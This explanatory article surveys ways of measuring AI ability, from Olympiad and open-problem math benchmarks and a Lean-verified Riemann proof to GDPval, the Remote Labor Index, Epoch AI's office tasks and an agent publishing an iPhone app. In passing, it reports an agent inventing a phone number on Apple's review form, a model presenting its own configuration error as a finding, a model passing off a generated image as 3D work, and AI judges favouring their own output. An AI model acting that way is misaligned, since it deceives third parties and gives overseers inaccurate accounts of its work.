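The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems for some of the world's best high school students, who must write full proofs. In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Official judges marked AI solutions the same way as the contestants'. Epoch AI points out that people had refined this grading system over decades, so AI researchers got a trusted test of written proofs without having to design one.

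The contest soon stopped distinguishing between the leading models. In an interview with Epoch AI, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that basically every frontier model had reached gold-medal level on the latest Olympiad.

Two systems that both reach gold-medal level may still differ greatly in ability, and a six-problem contest is too short to measure the difference. The contest also leaves out much of what researchers do. Contestants know that every problem has a solution a student can find in a few hours, whereas researchers often don't know whether the statement they are trying to prove is true, and they have to decide which questions are worth years of work.

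### Problems without an answer key

A benchmark can avoid saturation at the expert level by using problems that experts have not solved. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes one such collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems. Working mathematicians proposed the problems, and an editorial board of Bloom, Litt and Dan Romik sorted them into four tiers:

| Tier | What a solution would mean |
|---|---|
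| Moderately interesting | It would settle a question at least ten years old that two independent teams had worked on |
| Solid result | A strong researcher would be happy to produce work of this quality regularly |
| Major advance | A typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note |
| Breakthrough | It could be one of the year's best results in all of mathematics |

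Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks proposed solutions. This is possible because the solution to most of the problems is a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to test. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns in which every entry is 1 or −1 and any two rows match in exactly half of their places. Nobody could try all 2^446,224 ways to fill the grid, but a computer can quickly check a proposed solution by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

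The need for a verifier excludes many important questions and favours combinatorics and number theory. Epoch AI acknowledges that AI may be especially good at the kind of problem that remains. A verifier can also usually confirm only one of the two possible answers. For example, it can check a proposed matrix, but it can't establish that no matrix of the required kind exists. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that 10–40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept. It retires each problem once somebody solves it, because a later AI solution would not be a new discovery. It therefore doesn't report percentage scores.

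OpenAI is the only organisation that has bought access to the verifiers, which could give its systems an advantage over competitors. Access to an ordinary benchmark's grader and answers would make a company's scores suspect, but these problems have no known answers to leak. If a system found a matrix by testing millions of candidates against the verifier, the matrix would still be new.

AI had solved three of the 50 problems by about early August 2026, mostly less interesting ones, according to a comment on the newsletter Understanding AI. On August 12, Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, which a team of three people and Claude had found.

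Verifying a solution doesn't show who deserves credit for it. A day earlier, Epoch AI had credited people with solving a problem about a symmetry group called M23. One member of the team had said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions. After several similar cases, Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label in September for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI.

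Epoch AI has also removed some problems. Two had verifiers that might have rejected correct solutions, and the solutions to a third might all have been too large to check. Epoch AI dropped two more because solving them would not have been important enough. Even with automatic grading, people had to judge which problems were worth including.

### How many problems AI tries

Companies tend to announce the problems their systems solve, which makes it hard to know how often the systems fail. Epoch AI hopes that its fixed collection of problems will provide the missing "denominator", the number of problems attempted.

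On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems and disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems to its model (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the roughly 4,000 posed. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

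OpenAI supplied complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. By October 10, it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, out of 372 results. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in frontier mathematics. But people could not have read all 722 papers closely in four days, so more errors may have remained.

### The Riemann hypothesis, from statement to verification

The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains that the Riemann hypothesis of 1859 concerns the function's zeros, the points where it equals 0. Under the hypothesis, all the zeros except some well-understood "trivial" ones lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2. This would give the best possible limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from its predicted value.

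One of OpenAI's October papers proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis, which Alpöge had found with Claude. The release consisted of a four-page note, with no conventional paper, and about 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break.

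The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks:

| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the Riemann hypothesis? | Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
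| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted the exported proof |

Only the first check depended on people understanding the mathematics. Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis as the claim that every point where the zeta function is 0, other than the negative even numbers (−2, −4, −6, ...) and the number 1, has a real part of 1/2. Without the exception for the negative even numbers, which are the trivial zeros, the statement would be false, because the function is 0 at −2.

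The second exception involves the same difficulty as the 1/x example. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Mathlib has to assign it one. An early version of the formal statement left out this exception, until the mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the danger. If Mathlib's value had been 0, that point would have counted as a zero off the line, and anyone could have "disproved" the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines of Lean. The value is actually about −0.977, so the omission would have done no harm.

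The third check guards against code that proves a different theorem under a familiar name. The fourth addresses errors in the checkers. Third parties wrote some of the checkers in different programming languages, so one bug was unlikely to affect them all. Two others, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The checkers examined an exported copy of the proof, which malicious code in the original files could not influence.

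A Lean proof can also be flawed because it assumes what it is supposed to prove. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein describes a search of all 175,187 files for unproved assumptions. The theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. A separately written kernel then checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results they depend on and found no errors.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. All six kernels that Rubinstein ran on it accepted the proof. According to Artificial Wasteland, a person who trusts the checkers and Mathlib's definitions needs to read only about twenty lines of either version.

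Those lines show what the proof establishes, but not why it works. Rubinstein is writing a guide for human readers with the help of several AI systems. The November 22 version had 265 pages and still depended on thirteen numbered hypotheses that it did not fully prove. A proof checker had therefore verified the proof well before mathematicians could explain why it worked.

### Counting the famous problems

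Success on one famous problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, is weak evidence of how common such successes are. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. djbinder counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four.

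This method has two advantages over a company's list of results. A company can't improve the figure by announcing many solutions to obscure problems, and the long record provides a human baseline. But the number of mentions is a better measure of how much attention a problem gets than of its importance or difficulty. A problem with a memorable name may appear in the introductions of many papers that have little to do with it. AI companies also have more reason to work on famous problems, so the 32% may overstate how well AI does on less famous ones. OpenAI's rate of 6% on a much longer list is consistent with this, though it comes from one model with limited computing time.

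*Top 500 Open Math Problems* (ProofAtlas, 2026) ranks problems by importance, using AI models to compare them in pairs. OpenAI's October results addressed 90 of the 500. *TCS500 benchmark*, by Koucký and Rozhoň, covers theoretical computer science and includes only problems that were open on January 1, 2026. This cutoff makes it harder to favor problems that AI has already solved. The benchmark gives the probability that a problem now has a public solution, which allows for doubt about recent proofs.

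djbinder's count also bears on the concern that AI is mainly good at finding objects a program can test. Many conjectures say that something is always true, and a single counterexample disproves them. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in OpenAI's October release. Most of AI's results were general proofs, which a simple verifier can't check.

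### Real questions, few practical uses

Solving an open problem is real mathematical work, not a simulation of it, so there is no sim-to-real gap. The solution is also new knowledge, unlike the answer to a contest problem.

Mathematicians also cared about these questions before anyone used them to test AI. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that the October result on the zeta function had seemed like "complete science fiction". But a group called the Association for Human Mathematics, quoted in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), condemned OpenAI's release and said that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done".

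The results have had little effect outside mathematics so far. Aaronson, a computer scientist, knew of no direct practical uses for the October results. One result is a theoretically faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, but Aaronson does not expect anyone to use it soon. The result on the zeta function removes chance from some algorithms, but Leech and colleagues note that the versions that rely on chance are already fast.

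Aaronson nevertheless expects that some of the ideas would be useful once people understood them. Readable explanations are therefore important to the work's practical value, but neither Lean nor a verifier grades them.

### Whether the ability carries over to other work

Mathematics with a proof checker has most of the properties that Wei said make a task easy to train for, so strong results there may not carry over to work that is harder to check.

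There is good evidence that skill at easily checked mathematics carries over to mathematics that is harder to check. The Olympiad's judges accepted proofs in ordinary language, which are harder to grade than final answers. More than half of OpenAI's October results had no complete Lean proof, and few needed to be withdrawn in the first days. But even these proofs are easier to judge than a business plan, because mathematicians usually agree on whether a proof is right.

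Developing new theory is harder to assess. In July 2026, Epoch AI wrote that even AI's most impressive contributions had applied known techniques. Some of the October results fit this description. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that a trick from Sauer's work, and two papers that used it, had turned up in solutions to two completely different problems. The proof that no zero lies above 7/8 mainly made two existing methods compatible. Finding such connections is valuable, and people do much of their research this way. Alpöge's proof may contain more original ideas, but mathematicians need to understand it before they can judge.

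The evidence is weaker outside mathematics. In August, Epoch AI considered it possible, but not established, that AI was "getting better at everything all at once". In November, the month of the Riemann proof, the leading models still fell short of professional standards on office research tasks. A more direct test would be to train one copy of a model further on Lean proofs and another copy by the same amount on something else, then have people judge both copies' reports without knowing which is which.

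## Paid work and a published app: results that people must judge

Since 2025, several groups have given AI systems work that people must judge, because no program like Lean can check whether a sales forecast is convincing or whether a client would accept an advertisement. This work is much closer to ordinary jobs than mathematics is, but judging it is slow, and competent judges disagree.

### GDPval: blind comparison with professionals

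OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total wages among those that consist mostly of computer work.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, any files needed, and the professional's finished product. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a price quote as a spreadsheet, using a price list and World Health Organization standards. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks.

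Other professionals from the same occupation graded the published tasks by ranking unlabelled work from people and models. Each model attempted every task three times, and three people graded each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, each taking over an hour on average. The grading was not perfectly blind because models have recognisable habits, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

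A model's score is the share of comparisons in which the judge rated its work at least as good as the professional's. Claude Opus 4.1 led the first results with 47.6%. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

The judges agreed with each other 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when only one of them declared a tie. Judges who tossed a coin to pick the winner would agree 50% of the time. When new experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost to a professional, they preferred GPT-5's work in about 23% of cases.

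The new experts also rated about 29% of the losing work as unfit for use, including about 3% that would have been harmful or dangerously wrong. Most of the rest was usable but weaker than the professional's. GDPval's score counts every loss the same, whether the work was dangerously wrong or only slightly dull.

### What checking costs

A professional who uses AI also has to check its work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time is left to save if the professional lets a model try once, checks the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result is not good enough:

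expected time = model's time + checking time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time

On the published tasks, professionals needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to check a model's version. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%. If a professional tries GPT-5 first and redoes the work when its version isn't good enough, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, which saves only 11%. With GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 12.5%, the expected time rises to 464 minutes, so working alone is faster.

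If checking were instant, GPT-5 would cut the time to 251 minutes, a saving of 38%. AI is therefore less useful for work that is hard to check, as well as harder to test on it. The estimate makes the pessimistic assumption that the professional never repairs a flawed draft, but it also leaves out the harm from serious mistakes, which would reduce the benefit.

### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

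The Center for AI Safety's 2022 guide for benchmark designers advised against human judges, but its Remote Labor Index, built with Scale AI, depends on them. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected the index's 240 projects mostly by paying freelancers on Upwork for samples of past work (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025). Each project includes the client's instructions, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. In one, the client wanted a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds, based on photographs. On average, a project took 29 hours of human work and cost $633.

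Three judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The researchers had tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy a checklist and still look unprofessional.

The best system in the first results, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or six out of 240. The worst succeeded on two. These counts were too small to rank the systems by, so judges also compared the systems' work in pairs, and Mazeika and colleagues used the comparisons to calculate Elo ratings, with the freelancers' rating fixed at 1,000. Manus was rated 509. Newer models generally had higher ratings than older ones, which showed progress that the success rate was too coarse to show.

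Many failures were obvious. About 46% of the AI systems' deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, and 18% had corrupted or unusable files. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of their reliability than it seems. Two judges who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree 94.2% of the time, because both would reject nearly every project. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work improves and the decisions become harder.

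Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives success rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. With 240 projects, chance would typically move Fable 5's score by a little over 2 points, so its lead is clear.

Better models explain only part of the rise from 2.5%. Brand and Burnham report that the earliest tests allowed one hour per project and supplied little of the relevant software. The newer models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times the usual limit, because it costs more to run.

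### Why the two tests give such different pictures

In results from October 2025, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval and succeeded on 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index. Someone who read only one of the papers could have concluded that AI was close to matching professionals or that it could do almost none of their work, depending on which paper they read.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
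| Source of tasks | Professionals wrote them, based on their work | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Typical product | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | 3D models, videos, designs and audio |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Question for the judges | Which piece of work is better? | Would a client accept this as at least as good? |
| Best first score | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best later score | 74% | 15.8% |

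The type of product probably matters most. AI models were much better at text than at images, sound and 3D design, and the Remote Labor Index contains a lot of visual work. Visual work is common partly because Mazeika and colleagues left out work that judges could not easily inspect in the index's web-based viewer, such as the hidden parts of a website. They also excluded projects that need conversations with a client.

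Brand and Burnham suggest that the longer projects also make the Remote Labor Index harder, but when the Center for AI Safety later grouped projects by how long they had taken people, the models' success rates stayed level or rose slightly with length. AI took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but it could not do some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music from a recording. On GDPval, however, scores were lower on longer tasks.

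Neither test covers a whole job. Both give the AI everything it needs at the start and don't let it ask questions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. A third benchmark, APEX-Agents, is somewhat closer to real office work because it mixes relevant files with duplicates and unrelated projects. Brand and Burnham conclude that high scores on all three would mean that workers delegate more tasks to AI and spend more time planning and checking, not that AI could replace them.

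The choice of jobs is also disputed. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of GDP, arguing that AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields. Their benchmark leaves out government and real estate and includes chip design, cybersecurity and biology. That is sensible for tracking the most expensive models where they are likely to matter most. But it relies on a guess about where AI will matter, so it could miss an unexpected effect on ordinary office work.

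### When an AI model replaces the judge

Human judging is too expensive to repeat for every new model, so OpenAI trained an AI grader for GDPval. The grader agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, only 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. But it agreed with them less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models. The grader was itself based on GPT-5, and AI models tend to rate their own answers too highly.

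GDPval-AA, a version run by Artificial Analysis, uses no human graders. Brand and Burnham explain that Gemini 3 Pro compares two models' work on the 220 published tasks, and the results become Elo ratings. Because the grading doesn't include the professionals' work, GDPval-AA can show that one model is better than another, by Gemini's grading, but not whether either is as good as a professional.

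The Center for AI Safety tested directly whether an AI judge could replace people on the Remote Labor Index. It built an agent that opened both pieces of work and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers adjusted the agent's strictness until its overall pass rate for four older models matched the human judges' 3.3%. They then used it on two newer models:

| Model | Success rate, human judges | Success rate, AI judge |
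|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Even if the AI judge accepted every project that people accepted, it must also have passed about 12% of GPT-5.5's failed projects. These mistakes nearly tripled the score because so many of the projects had failed. On a test where models succeed 90% of the time, the same false-pass rate would add only about 1 point.

One project called for a floor plan and images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture of the room, but had made it with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. An AI judge could miss this, because it would have to open the 3D model in design software, which AI agents still operate poorly.

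The AI judge mostly ranked the models correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The Center for AI Safety considers it useful for tracking relative progress, but not for measuring how much work AI can do. However, the judge overstated relative progress, because it scored the older models accurately and the newer ones too high.

AI judges are more dependable when the criteria are narrow. In APEX-Agents, an AI judge checks answers in finance, consulting and law against a list of specific facts, an approach Brand and Burnham consider reasonable. This limits the tasks to ones whose answers somebody can list in advance.

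### Epoch AI tries to automate its own work

Epoch AI judged the models' work by the standard it already applied to its employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

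Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six recent models. None met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score nearly the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, but they are 17 points apart on office tasks. This suggests that models with similar scores on a general index can still differ in ways that matter to an employer. The office test is small, though, and reflects one organisation's taste, so another employer might rank the two models differently.

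A score of 65% does not mean that AI can do 65% of the work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that the models may have met the easier criteria, and that a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. That mistake would make the report unsafe to publish even if it met most of the other criteria.

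In the November research tasks, Hong found that models repeatedly reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is another reason to be wary of AI judges.

Epoch AI has already removed one task from the test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work, which is unusually direct evidence that success on a test carried over to a real job. However, removing tasks that AI has mastered keeps the average score down, so the average will understate progress if Epoch AI continues to remove them.

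### The case for open-world evaluations

GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's test all still give an agent a prepared task and grade what it hands in. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue for going further by running a few long trials in real settings and judging them from records of what the agent did. People may step in when the agent gets stuck. Project Vend, in which Claude ran an office shop, is one of their examples.

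Their main argument resembles Wei's claim that "whatever is precise enough to benchmark is also precise enough to optimize for". Some platforms that run benchmarks are also used to train models, so a model may have trained on very similar tasks even if the test tasks stay secret. High scores can then overstate how well the model would do in an unfamiliar setting, just as passing tests overstated the quality of many software fixes that METR's maintainers rejected.

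Benchmarks can also understate ability. An agent may fail a web task only because it can't pass a site's test for human users, which a person could complete for it in seconds. Benchmarks must also limit spending on each task. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on a trial in which Claude wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, and nobody could afford that for each of several hundred test items. A benchmark therefore measures average performance on a limited budget, while Kapoor and colleagues want to know the most an agent can achieve with enough money and some help.

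### An agent publishes an iPhone app

Kapoor and colleagues started a project called CRUX to run such trials regularly. In the first, an agent had to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They kept the programming easy because many benchmarks already test it. They were more interested in the other steps, such as putting a privacy policy online, preparing screenshots, filling in Apple's forms and passing a review by Apple's staff.

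The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and controlled a virtual Mac, with its own email and developer accounts. Setting this up took people about eight hours and cost $50. Two practice runs, which stopped before contacting Apple, revealed faults in the setup. The researchers told the agent that it was taking part in a test and that they would count its unnecessary requests for help.

The agent took 45 minutes to build a breathing exercise app and submit it to Apple, which took ten days to approve it. Building and submitting the app cost about $25, but the whole trial cost about $1,000 because the agent checked every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being told to, the agent cut the cost of waiting from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost $8,400.

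People stepped in five times. Four of these were due to Apple's rules or faults in the setup, such as a crash of the software that ran the agent. The agent was at fault only once, when it could not find login details it had already received.

The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for a real one. Apple approved the app, and the researchers discovered the fake number only when they later checked the records. They suspect the agent may have made it up because it knew it was in a test.

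The trial counted as a success if the app was published, so Apple's reviewers were in effect the graders. They approved the app despite the false number, a sound switch that did nothing and a screenshot with visible formatting errors. The trial therefore shows that an agent could get an app published, but not that it could make one worth downloading. It also did not test how the agent would respond to criticism, because Apple raised no objections.

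### What a single run can show

Kapoor and colleagues list several weaknesses of open-world evaluations:

- Other researchers cannot repeat them exactly.
- With one or a few runs, luck may affect the results more than any difference between agents.
- Judging the work can take an expert a long time.
- The records are too long to read in full, so evaluators may miss errors.
- When people help, it is hard to say how much of the success belongs to the agent.
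- The internet changes, so a later agent may find hints that an earlier one could not.

The researchers reply that the trials are meant as early warnings, not rankings, so one success can be enough. If an agent published an app in only one of every five attempts, a company that needed its app in the store would find it unreliable. But a spammer paying $25 per attempt would, on average, get a published app for every $125 spent, not counting the cost of waiting, which less frequent checks would reduce. The researchers told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it so that the company could prepare for large numbers of automated submissions.

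A failure would have been much less informative, because it might have come from a weak setup, bad luck or a missing permission. It would not have shown that spammers had nothing to gain from trying. Open-world evaluations are therefore better evidence that AI can now do something than that it still can't.

Researchers could also track progress by repeating the same trial with each new generation of models. Epoch AI expects more tests of whole jobs to take the form of repeated case studies. Kapoor and colleagues have published their agent's records so that others can check the analysis. But this makes a fair repeat harder, because a later agent could find the records online and learn how the first one got its app approved.
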